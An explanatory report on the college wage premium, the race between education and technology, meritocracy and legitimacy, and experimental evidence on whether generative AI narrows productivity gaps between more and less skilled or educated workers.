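# Returns to education and the legitimacy of meritocracy when cognitive work is automated

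## What are the returns to education, and what do they have to do with meritocracy?

The returns to education are the extra earnings people get from more schooling. Meritocracy is the idea that positions and rewards should go by merit, with everyone given a fair start. American college graduates earn far more than people who stopped at high school, and the belief that degrees reward talent and effort has helped make that gap look fair. Generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or analysis on request, now does much of the work that degrees prepared people for. If the pay gap shrinks as a result, that belief may weaken too, and some writers expect political trouble to follow.

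### What a degree pays

The college wage premium is the gap in average pay between workers with a college degree and workers with only a high school diploma. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) uses a large household survey to calculate it for Americans aged 25 to 64. The raw gap was about 47% in 1961 and 75% in 2023. Adjusting for age and race lowers the 2023 figure only slightly, to 71%.

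Economists usually state the premium as a logarithm. If a graduate earns $40 an hour and a high school worker earns $25, the ratio is 1.6, so the graduate earns 60% more, and the natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47. The unit is the log point, but some economists write this gap as 0.47, while others count in hundredths and write 47 log points. For small gaps, the number of hundredths is close to the percentage difference, but for large gaps the percentage is noticeably higher, as with the 60% here.

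The premium is a ratio, so it can fall because graduates earn less or because high school workers earn more. If the graduate's pay drops from $40 to $35 while the high school worker still earns $25, the premium falls from 60% to 40%. It also falls to 40% if the graduate stays at $40 and the high school worker gets a raise to about $28.60. A chart of the premium would look the same in both cases, though the workers would probably feel differently about them.

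The measured college wage premium also depends on the data. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a blog post that reprints an economics abstract, reports a premium of 0.626 log points in 2022, or 87% more pay. Bengali and colleagues found a much lower premium for 2023, but they used annual earnings, while the abstract's figure comes from a different file of the same survey. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that the premium collapsed between 2022 and 2023.

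A related measure is the return to schooling: the percentage by which one more year of education raises a worker's wage. The standard way to estimate it is an equation from the economist Jacob Mincer, which Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025), in *Causal Returns to Education*, set out as follows:

ln(earnings) = α + β × schooling + γ₁ × experience + γ₂ × experience² + error

Schooling is measured in years. Experience is usually estimated as age minus years of schooling minus six, and its squared term lets pay rise quickly early in a career and level off later. The number of interest is β, the coefficient on schooling. If β is 0.07, each extra year of schooling goes with roughly 7% more pay.

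Multiplying the return to a year of schooling by four gives a poor estimate of the college premium. Four years at 7% comes to a bit over 30%, less than half of the American premium. The equation assigns the same percentage to every year of schooling, from secondary school to the last year of a degree, so it can miss whatever is special about finishing college.

### Why the premium is not the effect of college

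Graduates differ from other workers before they enrol, because ability, motivation, family background and access to credit all affect who goes to college. Most of these factors also affect earnings. Nobody can observe what a graduate would have earned without college, but if the $40 graduate in the earlier example would have earned $30, then college accounts for 0.29 of the 0.47 gap (the step from $30 to $40). The other 0.18 (from $25 to $30) would exist without college.

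Because of this split, a falling premium does not by itself show that college has become less useful. If AI software removed the advantage of quick learners, with or without a degree, the 0.18 would shrink and the premium would fall, but going to college would still raise this person's pay by as much as before. The premium can also fall because colleges start to admit people who would have earned less anyway.

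To estimate the missing $30, economists look for circumstances that gave some people more schooling than others for reasons unrelated to talent, such as a change in the school-leaving age or living near a college. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos gathered 182 estimates from 140 studies in 55 countries. Simple comparisons gave an average return of 7.0% per year of schooling, while estimates that used such circumstances gave 9.7%.

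One would expect the opposite if simple comparisons merely attributed the effects of talent to schooling. One explanation is that surveys record schooling with errors, which lowers the simple estimates. Another is that the accidents tend to affect people who would otherwise have left school early and who may gain unusually much from staying. Publication bias probably matters too. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos cite an earlier review in which correcting for it removed about two-thirds of the difference. The effect is also not universal, since one study of a German schooling reform found no gain in earnings.

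These studies are good evidence that schooling raises pay, but much weaker evidence of how much of an American graduate's 75% pay premium comes from college, because many of them concern teenagers whom the law kept in school. Part of a degree's payoff may also come from signalling, where the degree reveals ability the worker already had.

The returns to college also depend on its cost, which includes tuition and the wages a student gives up. At $25 an hour, four years of full-time work would pay around $200,000, though an eighteen-year-old would rarely earn that much. Bengali and colleagues therefore treat the returns to college as the wage premium combined with the costs of attending. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reported that a four-year degree cost 40% more in 2022–2023 than in 2000–2001, while the premium was only slightly lower. College became a worse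 investment over those years, mostly because it cost more.

Selection into college also bears on whether degrees are fair. Influential research found that graduates do about equally well in the labour market whatever their family background, and many took this to mean that college is a "great equalizer". Zheng, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is College Really "the" Equalizer?*, question that reading because the pattern may largely reflect who goes to college rather than the effect of a degree. If the poor students who get there are unusually driven, they might have caught up with their richer classmates even without a degree.

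### Merit and legitimacy

Philosophers use "meritocracy" in two main senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) explains. The first is a way to choose rulers. Imperial China examined candidates for its bureaucracy, and Plato wanted philosophers to govern because he thought ruling takes skills that most people lack. The second is a theory of fair reward, which holds that jobs and income should go to people on their merits, given equal opportunity.

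Nobody has shown that the two senses of meritocracy must be accepted or rejected together. A voter can consistently want pay to follow merit and still want one person, one vote. The same voter could decide that high salaries are mostly luck and still prefer competent officials. People arguing about AI and meritocracy often assume that a view about pay implies a view about government because the same word covers both.

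Equal opportunity is part of the definition of fair reward. A race in which some runners get a head start is unfair even if the medal goes to whoever finishes first. The rules entitle that runner to the medal, but another may deserve it. Philosophers call what a person morally deserves "desert", and distinguish it from what the rules grant. Similarly, an employer owes a graduate the salary in their contract, but that does not establish that the graduate deserves to earn so much more than a cleaner.

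When meritocrats discuss income, they most often take merit to mean economic contribution. In simple economic models, each worker's wage equals the extra output that the worker adds, so pay matches contribution. Real labour markets fit these models less neatly, but the models show why technological change is awkward for this definition of merit. If software becomes able to do an analyst's work, the analyst's contribution and pay both fall, even though the analyst is as clever and hard-working as before.

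"Legitimacy" has a similar double meaning. In the moral sense, an institution is legitimate if its power is justified. In the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if people believe in its authority. Perceived legitimacy is legitimacy in this descriptive sense, the belief that an institution or a distribution of rewards is rightful, whether or not it is. The political theorist David Beetham's view falls between the two. He held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's own beliefs.

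Surveys can measure whether people think a system is legitimate, but not whether it is fair, since people may be content with an unfair system or furious at a fair one. Most of the worries about AI and meritocracy are predictions about what people will believe, so evidence could prove them wrong. The claim that unequal pay was never deserved needs a moral argument, because wage data cannot establish it.

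### How researchers look for an effect of AI

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. It does not count lost jobs. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared occupations near the top of the exposure scale with those near the bottom. It found wages 4.9% lower in the more exposed occupations in official data, but no statistically detectable change in employment.

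Many studies try to separate the effect of AI from other changes after 2022 by using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) ranked occupations by an exposure index that predates ChatGPT, took the top and bottom quarters, and measured how much an extra year of schooling raised pay in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Subtracting the change in the less exposed group removes the effect of anything that hit both groups alike, such as inflation. The remainder is the estimated effect of AI, provided that the return to schooling would otherwise have moved in parallel in the two groups. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the release, but not whether they would have stayed parallel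 without AI.

### The argument in five claims

The case that AI endangers meritocracy, and politics along with it, runs through five separate claims:

1. AI makes cognitive skill less scarce.
2. Degrees then pay less.
3. People stop believing that rewards follow merit.
4. They trust political institutions less.
5. Support for governing AI suffers.

AI governance, the subject of the last claim, means the laws, public bodies, standards and tests that people use to direct and restrain AI.

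The claims need not form a chain. Each can fail while the others hold, and several can be true for reasons unrelated to the step before. The argument is fragile if it is read as a chain, because someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming that all the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 17%.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that with AI, knowledge that people can write down and teach becomes abundant, while judgment that comes from practice stays scarce. Schooling mostly supplies the first kind, so its return falls in their model. The economist Loury (2026) asks whether AI will substitute for intelligence or complement it. If it substitutes for intelligence, it works like eyeglasses, which made poor eyesight nearly irrelevant to getting a job. If it complements intelligence, a top lawyer with AI pulls further ahead of an average one. Loury expects AI mostly to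 complement intelligence at first, with inequality growing before it narrows. On that view, the rewards to ability will not fall for at least a while, so people will not yet have that reason to be disillusioned with meritocracy.

Some economic models assume an answer to this question. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), for example, assumes that AI complements cognitive labour less than it complements manual labour. This is reasonable for studying the effects of taxes under that condition, but it isn't evidence that the condition holds.

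Degrees could also lose value for reasons that have little to do with AI. The premium stopped growing around 2000, long before ChatGPT, and Bengali told McKay that she would not attribute the pattern specifically to AI.

In *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, Bruenig (2026) suggests that a fall in the economic value of intelligence could change beliefs about merit, a prospect she finds "quite thrilling". Industrial machines reduced the economic value of physical strength, and AI might do the same to intelligence. The idea that clever people are owed twenty times anyone else's income would then look much less plausible. This is an opinion essay, and Bruenig offers no data on what people believe. She also acknowledges that society might pick some other marker of merit and carry on as before.

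People could lose trust in politics while still believing that merit should be rewarded. Turchin, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, argues that AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise against the political order. They need only be ambitious and out of work to do so, and they may well be angry because they still believe in rewarding merit. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more inclined to see the political system as "rigged", especially if they valued their work for more than the pay. This is an association, and people who already think the system is rigged may also be more likely to expect harm from AI.

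At the last step, people who distrust government might either oppose or support AI regulation. Someone who thinks officials are incompetent may not want them in charge of AI, or may dislike AI companies even more and want strict rules anyway.

A falling premium could instead make society seem more legitimate, because it narrows the gap between graduates and everyone else. Most American adults do not have a four-year degree, and some of them may find a smaller gap fairer. Bruenig welcomes this possibility, but it depends on where the money goes. The premium compares workers only with other workers, so it would not reflect a shift of income from all of them to the owners of AI firms, which Loury considers a real prospect. The gap between the $40 graduate and the $25 high school worker could then close while both fell further behind those owners.

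## How did earlier waves of automation change the college wage premium?

Before generative AI, new technology usually increased employers' demand for educated workers. The college wage premium still fell in some decades because the supply of graduates grew even faster. Economists describe this as a race between education and technology, in which the premium rises when demand for graduates grows faster than supply.

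### The supply-and-demand model

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used this idea to explain 24 years of American pay, and Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, took it back to 1915. Goldin and Katz sort all workers into a college group and a high school group, and split people with some college evenly between the two. The model then comes down to one equation:

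ln(college wage ÷ high school wage) = [D − ln(college labour ÷ high school labour)] ÷ σ

The left side is the premium in logs. D is relative demand, meaning how many graduates employers want compared with workers without degrees, and the logarithm beside it is relative supply. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how readily employers swap one group for the other when relative wages change. If they swap readily, employers will hire many more graduates after a small drop in graduates' relative pay.

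Suppose demand grows by 3% a year, supply grows by 2%, and σ is 1.6. The premium then rises by (3 − 2) ÷ 1.6, or about 0.6 log points (hundredths of a log unit) a year, and a little more than 6 log points over ten years. If the high school wage stayed at $25 an hour, a graduate who started at $40 would end up earning about $42.60, and the premium would rise from 60% to 70%. If supply grew by 4% instead, the premium would fall at the same rate.

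The equation comes from a formula for the output of the whole economy:

Output = [α(a × college labour)^ρ + (1 − α)(b × high school labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here a and b are the productivity of each group, and α is the share of work activities that goes to college workers. If each group's wage equals the extra output that one more worker would add, dividing one wage by the other and taking logs gives the first equation, with

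D = σ × ln[α ÷ (1 − α)] + (σ − 1) × ln(a ÷ b)

Technology can therefore favour graduates by shifting work towards them (α rises) or by making them more productive at the work they already do (a rises relative to b). The second route raises their relative pay only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, employers would mainly need fewer graduates as each became more productive.

Economists can't observe D directly, so they use wages and worker numbers to estimate σ and then infer D. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) did this for 1914 to 2017 in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*. They assumed that demand followed a smooth trend and checked how the premium moved when supply deviated from its own trend. A 10% increase in the relative supply of college workers cut their relative wage by about 6%, which makes σ about 1.62. Goldin and Katz had earlier found 1.64, and most estimates fall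 between 1 and 2.5.

Because D is calculated as a remainder, it includes everything other than the number of graduates that affects relative pay, such as union contracts and minimum wages as well as computers.

### From the high school movement to the 1980s

The table gives average annual changes in log points. The rows up to 2000 come from Goldin and Katz, and the last row comes from Autor and colleagues, whose data and σ differ slightly.

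| Period | Premium | Relative supply | Relative demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1940 | −0.56 | 3.19 | 2.27 |
| 1940–1960 | −0.51 | 2.63 | 1.79 |
| 1960–1970 | +0.69 | 2.55 | 3.69 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.74 | 4.99 | 3.77 |
| 1980–1990 | +1.51 | 2.53 | 5.01 |
| 1990–2000 | +0.58 | 2.03 | 2.98 |
| 1999–2017 | +0.20 | 1.96 | 2.28 |

Demand for college workers grew in every row. In the periods when the premium fell, supply was growing faster still.

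In the early twentieth century, the important credential was a high school diploma. Only about 5% of American workers had one in 1910, and clerks earned far more than manual workers. Then towns across the country built public high schools. The supply of high school graduates relative to other workers grew by 31.5 log points between 1890 and 1910, and by 89.9 over the next twenty years. The premium for white-collar work fell by about 23%.

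In 1926 the economist Paul Douglas wrote that the old advantages were "being squeezed out of white-collar work", and he partly blamed office machines, which let less skilled people do clerical jobs. This episode is probably the closest historical parallel to the current worry about AI and graduates, but Goldin and Katz think Douglas was mostly wrong about the machines. Pay fell almost as much in white-collar occupations where the technology had hardly changed. They also estimate that the growth in schooling alone should have lowered the white-collar premium by 35.6 log points, more than the actual drop of 25.7, so growth in demand for educated workers must have sped up.

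The 1940s suggest that changes in D, the demand for graduates, don't always reflect technology. The college wage premium fell by 1.86 log points a year that decade, which the model can explain only if demand for graduates shrank. Goldin and Katz point to wartime wage policy, strong industrial unions and the demand for production workers, rather than a ten-year reversal in the effect of technology. Together, these factors held the premium about 14 log points below its expected level in 1949. It rebounded in the 1950s.

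As baby boomers finished college in the 1970s, the relative supply of college-educated workers grew by 5% a year. Demand also grew quickly, at almost 4% a year, but supply outpaced it and the premium fell. Unions probably added to the fall, because most of their members had no degree and many of their contracts tied wages to inflation, which was high.

The trend reversed after 1980, and the college wage premium rose from 39% that year to 79% in 2000, according to McKay. Growth in the supply of college workers had also dropped by half, so computers cannot be credited with the whole rise. Americans born in 1951 had almost six more years of schooling than those born in 1876, but those born over the next fifteen years had hardly any more schooling than that. Goldin and Katz calculate that the premium would have fallen if the supply of college workers had kept growing after 1980 as fast as it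 did between 1960 and 1980. Immigration explains only about a tenth of the increase in the premium, because immigrants included many graduates as well as many people with little schooling.

Autor and colleagues compared the years after 1979 with the four decades before, when the premium had drifted down. They attribute 62% of the turnaround to slower growth in the supply of college-educated workers and 38% to faster growth in demand for them. Katz (2025) updates these shares to roughly three-quarters and one-quarter in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*. The shares explain only why the trend changed. Technology still mattered in both periods, since the premium would have fallen in each without growing demand.

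There is decent evidence that technology drove much of the growth in demand for graduates. Individual firms and industries hired a larger share of graduates even as graduates became more expensive, which is hard to explain by a fall in union power alone. The exact amount is less certain. In the slides for the same talk, Katz cites work by Vogel (2024) in which adding the minimum wage to the model makes the slowdown in demand since the 1990s look smaller.

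### What computers did to routine work

The race model treats technology as a single quantity that rises over time, so it cannot explain why computers in particular helped graduates. The usual explanation comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane, who in 2003 shifted the focus from workers to tasks.

Conventional computers follow only the rules a programmer has written, so they could take over routine tasks such as adding up a payroll, filing records or repeating the same weld. They could not negotiate a contract or diagnose an unusual illness, because nobody could write down all the rules for doing so, but they made the people who do this work more productive by giving them faster calculations and quick access to records. They had little effect on cleaning an office or caring for an elderly person, which require eyesight, movement and common sense that programmers also couldn't specify.

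Clerks and production workers, most of whom had no degree, did much of the routine work, while graduates did much of the analytical work. So computers widened the average pay gap between the two groups. But Goldin and Katz note that computers also reduced demand for many college-educated workers whose own jobs were routine, while people with postgraduate training gained. Overall, employment and pay did best at the top, fairly well at the bottom and worst in the middle, a pattern economists call polarisation.

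According to Autor and colleagues, a year of college raised pay by about 8 log points in 1980 and 14 in 2017. The return to a year of postgraduate study rose from 7 to 18 log points, while the return to a year of school before college was about the same in 2017 as in 1980.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) examined automation more directly by comparing groups of workers, defined by education and demographic characteristics, according to how many of their tasks machines had taken over. According to Katz's summary, differences in this exposure explain the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. This account differs from the race model, in which technology mostly makes people better at their jobs, because workers whose tasks are automated have to compete for the work that remains.

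Bengali and colleagues show that the real pay of men with only a high school diploma has mostly drifted down since 1980. The simplest race model explains this badly. In that model, technology that only makes graduates more productive should also raise high school workers' pay, though by less, because the two groups work together and output goes up. Displacement helps explain the decline because it can lower pay outright, particularly with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, where the machine is barely cheaper than the worker. A self-checkout that saves a shop very little can still remove a cashier's job, and it adds little output that would create new ones. Weaker unions and a falling real minimum wage would have hurt the same men, so displacement is probably not the only cause.

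### Why the premium stalled before AI

Economists disagree about when the premium stopped growing. McKay puts the start of the plateau around 2000, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo put it around 2010, and Katz finds that the premium kept rising until 2015. Part of the disagreement is probably about who counts as a graduate. Bengali and colleagues compare people with exactly a college degree to those with exactly a high school diploma, while the series that Katz updates also includes people with postgraduate degrees, whose pay kept rising. If this explains the difference, the premium for a bachelor's degree stopped growing before the premium for a postgraduate degree.

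The college wage premium stalled mainly because of what happened to graduates' pay. Real earnings for workers with a high school education had barely changed since the 1980s, while college graduates' earnings rose until about 2000, slipped, and began rising again only in the recovery from the 2007–2009 recession.

#### Slower growth in demand

Growth in the supply of graduates cannot by itself explain why the college wage premium stopped rising. People with at least a bachelor's degree went from 31% of the labour force in 2000 to 45% in early 2025, but the supply of graduates was also growing in the 1980s, when the premium rose sharply.

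Bengali and colleagues tested this with a more flexible version of the race model. They divided workers into 16 groups by age and sex, because women's share of college-educated workers had risen from under 40% in the early 1960s to about half. They also dropped the standard assumptions that demand for graduates grows at a steady rate and that σ is constant.

A model fitted to data from 1961–1996 and run forward overpredicts the 2023 college wage premium by about 25 log points. When Bengali and colleagues fitted the later years separately, the upward trend in demand for graduates was only a quarter as steep. The elasticity of substitution between graduates and high school workers (σ) had also risen from 2.5 to about 6, meaning employers had become much more willing to hire high school workers in place of graduates. In their preferred model, demand pushed the premium up strongly until the mid-1980s,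 more weakly after that, and down from around 2010.

Job advertisements point the same way. The ratio of online postings asking for a degree to those that didn't fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 in 2020. This may be partly because more shops, warehouses and restaurants moved their advertisements online.

I would put more weight on the slowdown itself than on the new value of σ.

The later estimate is based on 27 years of data, and its margin of error runs from about 3 to over 30. The preferred model also implies that by the end of the period, extra graduates were raising the premium. This makes little economic sense, and Bengali and colleagues hesitate to read much into it. A deeper limitation is that a curve that bends downward describes falling demand without explaining why it fell.

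#### Fewer new technologies

In *New Technologies and the College Premium*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025) propose that graduates' main advantage is learning to use new technology faster than other people. The advantage wears off as each technology becomes standard and everyone else catches up. For example, using a computer once required a trained operator, but now almost everyone carries a computer.

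In their model, the premium depends on the mix of new and old technologies in use. If inventions arrive at a constant rate, however high, the mix and the premium stay the same. If the rate increases, more of the tools in workplaces are unfamiliar, and the premium rises for a while. It eventually comes back down, even if the faster pace is permanent, because the additional new technologies become old and the mix returns to what it was.

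To measure the pace, they searched American patents for two-word technical phrases that were not in ordinary English before 1930. They kept the phrases that appeared in at least 100 patents and matched them to Wikipedia articles about technologies, which gave 5,949 technologies. They dated each one to the year when the number of patents mentioning it began to rise rapidly, then looked for the same phrases in 300 million job postings from 2010 to 2023.

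Jobs involving a brand-new technology were in occupations where, on average, 56% of workers had degrees, compared with 35% for technologies 80 years old. The number of new technologies per year was 25 to 30 before 1970, reached about 250 in the late 1980s, and then declined until the early 2000s. When Hassan and colleagues put this boom into their model, the premium rose by 27 log points between 1980 and 2010, compared with an actual rise of 28, and then levelled off.

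The match is less impressive than it looks, because that exercise holds the supply of graduates fixed. When supply in the model grows as it actually did, it lowers the premium by 80 log points, and other changes in technology, which the model doesn't explain, have to raise it by 80 to offset this. The boom in new technology adds the remaining 25. That is about a quarter of the total growth in demand for graduates, which is still a lot for something measured independently of wages.

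The technologies' dates are also rough. Their list has USB storage as the top new technology of 1950, decades before USB existed. Errors like this matter less for the overall trend, and the boom of the 1980s and 1990s also appears when they skip the Wikipedia step or require 1,000 patents instead of 100.

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) describe a "great reversal" in the demand for skill and cognitive tasks, which they explain by how a technology spreads. Firms need many skilled people while they install a new system and redesign work around it, and fewer once it is running. On this view, demand for graduates could fall after 2000 even though computers were more common than ever. Katz still lists the slowdown in demand for cognitive skills in the 2000s as a puzzle.

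#### A change in the graduates

A worker's wage depends on both the price of skill and how much skill the worker has. All of these explanations assume that the price changed, but the premium can also fall because graduates have less skill on average. If employers pay $20 for a unit of skill and the average graduate has two units, the graduate earns $40. If later graduates average only 1.9 units, they earn $38, and their premium over a high school worker who earns $25 falls from 60% to 52%, even though employers want skill just as much as before.

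Fonseca and co-authors argue in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* that differences in how productive workers were, more than the price of skill, drove the swings in the college wage premium. They built a model of Americans from 1940 to 2020 who choose how much schooling to get and how much to learn on the job. It reproduces the W shape of the premium, which fell in the 1940s, recovered, fell in the 1970s and rose again. In the model, more recent generations also start out with less skill and learn more slowly.

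This is a serious rival to the race model, but the evidence for it is indirect. The rival model's estimates of workers' skills come from their earnings, just as the race model's estimates of demand come from wages. Both could be partly right, since the average graduate's skills may change at the same time as employers' demand. Testing the same skills in successive generations of graduates would help separate the two effects.

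### Has the British premium collapsed?

Graduates in Britain seem at first to have fared much worse. Fore (2025), in *Gen Z grads in the U.K. are earning 30% less than millennials*, cites a Bloomberg analysis of government data that found the graduate premium has halved since 2007 and the average graduate's salary is down 30% after inflation.

The halved premium, however, compares graduates' pay with the minimum wage, not with the pay of the typical worker who didn't go to university. Suppose a graduate earns twice the minimum wage, a premium of 100%. If the government raises the minimum by a third and nobody else's pay changes, the premium falls to 50%, even though the graduate earns as much as before, both in pounds and compared with most non-graduates.

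The 30% figure covers graduates of all working ages, so it doesn't establish the headline's claim about young graduates today and those of fifteen years ago. A proper check would compare official figures for graduate and non-graduate pay over the same years, which Fore doesn't do. Without that comparison, the British numbers are weak evidence of a collapse in the college wage premium. They would be weak evidence about AI either way, because most of the period came before ChatGPT.

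### What carries over to AI

The arithmetic of the race should still hold. If AI stopped the growth in demand for graduates while supply kept growing by 2% a year, the premium would fall by about 1.2 log points a year with a σ of 1.62, but by only 0.3 with a σ of 6. Forecasts could therefore differ fourfold because of uncertainty about σ, even if AI's effect on demand were known exactly.

The supply of graduates would also change. If fewer young people went to college because it paid less, the premium would fall more slowly or recover. This would take a long time, because people work for around forty years and each year's graduates are a small part of the workforce. The high school movement took decades to reduce the white-collar premium.

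The history is much less useful for predicting demand for graduates. Goldin and Katz could fit ninety years of data with fairly steady growth in demand, but the same model overpredicts the premium of the 2020s. The rule about routine tasks depended on programmers having to write out instructions, so it doesn't apply to modern AI, which learns from examples and can draft a letter or analyse data without anyone specifying how. Computers can now do the analytical work that they once made more valuable. Autor and Thompson (2025) found that automating a job can raise or lower the expertise it requires, so whether AI lowers graduates' pay depends partly on which of their tasks it takes over.

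The older theories disagree about whether AI should raise or lower the premium at first. If AI is another technology that graduates master first, as in the model of Hassan and colleagues, it should raise the premium for some years before lowering it. If it replaces analytical work as computers replaced routine work, the premium could fall immediately. Marginal Revolution reports a fall since 2022, which fits the second possibility better. However, Katz lists remote work, inflation and a tight labour market alongside AI as possible reasons why the premium has dropped below the model's predictions since the pandemic.

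## Does generative AI help less skilled and less educated workers more?

In most experiments, generative AI has raised the output of weaker workers more than that of stronger ones. However, nearly all of these experiments compared people doing the same job, who tend to have similar schooling. In one experiment that directly compared people with more and less education, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in their performance, but only while they could use it.

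### The early experiments

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran one of the first experiments in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they recruited 444 college-educated professionals (453 in a later version of the paper), including marketers, consultants and managers. They paid each one to do two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT and the other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups went through the same hassle. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

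The group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut this by 11 minutes and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to above about two-thirds of it.

People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had done well kept their grades. Both groups saved time. In the later version, the correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

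The grades converged largely because ChatGPT had written most of the texts. Most people with access handed in its text with little or no editing, and Noy and Zhang found that the editing did not improve grades.

Dell'Acqua and co-authors ran a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom got GPT-4. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by Harvard D3, the institute behind the research, reports that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of a product-development assignment, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half of an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

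On a second assignment, the consultants did worse with GPT-4. They had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with a clue in interview notes, and GPT-4 missed the clue. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also got a short lesson in writing prompts. So the gains depended on whether GPT-4 could do the task, and the consultants had no obvious way to tell.

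Both of these experiments used artificial assignments, but Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents doing their normal jobs for a large software company. The company introduced an AI tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The tool followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

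Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, but the gain was about 30% for less skilled and newer agents. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The likely explanation is that the tool had learned from past conversations what good agents do, and passed it on through its suggestions. Weaker agents' chats began to read more like those of stronger agents. The best agents had little to learn from the suggestions but followed them more and more anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that future versions of the tool will therefore have fewer original solutions to learn from.

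Software developers seem to follow the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three company experiments with 4,867 developers. Developers randomly given an assistant that suggests code completed 26% more tasks, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it, but this difference between groups is probably even more uncertain than the overall effect.

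### Why these results are not about education

"Less skilled" workers in these experiments are less skilled than their colleagues. A consultant in the bottom half at Boston Consulting Group still passed one of the more selective hiring processes in business, and everyone in Noy and Zhang's experiment had been to college.

AI could narrow the gaps among graduates and still widen the gap between graduates and everyone else. Suppose two graduates write 8 and 12 reports a month, and a worker without a degree writes 6. With AI, the graduates write 13 and 14, and the other worker writes 8. The gap between the two graduates shrinks from 4 to 1, but the average graduate's lead over the worker without a degree grows from 4 to 5.5. An experiment on graduates alone would show only the narrowing.

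To test whether AI helps less educated people more, a study needs a task that education helps with, as well as participants with different amounts of schooling. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) gave AI to a representative sample of working-age people in Britain. But Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that, without AI, the more educated participants did no better than the others, so there was no gap for AI to close.

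### An experiment across education levels

Cruces and colleagues designed their own experiment to compare groups with different levels of education. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 people in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The 520 in the lower-education group had a high school diploma and had completed less than half of a further degree, if any. The 654 in the higher-education group had completed more than half of one. About 29% of the higher group had not finished their degree, so the contrast is milder than the one between American college graduates and people who stopped at high school.

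Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, and an accompanying report with text, a chart and a table. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution, and could earn up to about $18 in gift cards for good work. A randomly selected half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI.

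The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the lower-education group without AI set to zero.

| | Without AI | After getting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, lower education | 0 | 1.24 |
| Main task, higher education | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| **Gap** | **0.55** | **0.14** |
| Follow-up questions, lower education | 0 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up questions, higher education | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| **Gap** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

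On the main task, AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people from 0.548 to 0.139, about 75%. Less educated people who used AI also did much better than more educated people who didn't. With AI, the share who found the root cause of the problem rose from 50% to 84% in the less educated group and from 65% to 88% in the more educated group.

The 75% estimate is imprecise. The remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.31, and 0.31 is more than half of the original gap. AI very likely narrowed the gap, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

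Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers, and its marks might be biased toward a related model's writing style. To check this, Cruces and colleagues had two economics students mark a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI. The students' marks closely matched the model's, with correlations above 0.9. The gap also narrowed for the content of the answers, not only for the writing.

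A bigger limitation is that the researchers had set up much of the task in advance. The boss's report was already loaded into the assistant, so participants didn't have to work out what information to give it. Everyone with access also had a short tutorial and a question that someone else had framed. In an ordinary job, finding the right information and noticing that there is a problem are often most of the work, and education might help more with those.

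Access to AI is rarely equal outside an experiment. Even in this experiment, 77% of the higher group had used AI before, compared with 68% of the lower group. Cruces and colleagues cite Imas and Shukla (2026), who find that more educated workers already use AI more. An AI assistant could narrow the gap among its users but widen it overall if most of them are graduates.

#### Why a gap remained

The two groups used the assistant about equally, according to the chat logs. People in both groups sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with around 61% of the task. About two-thirds of each group simply asked for a draft.

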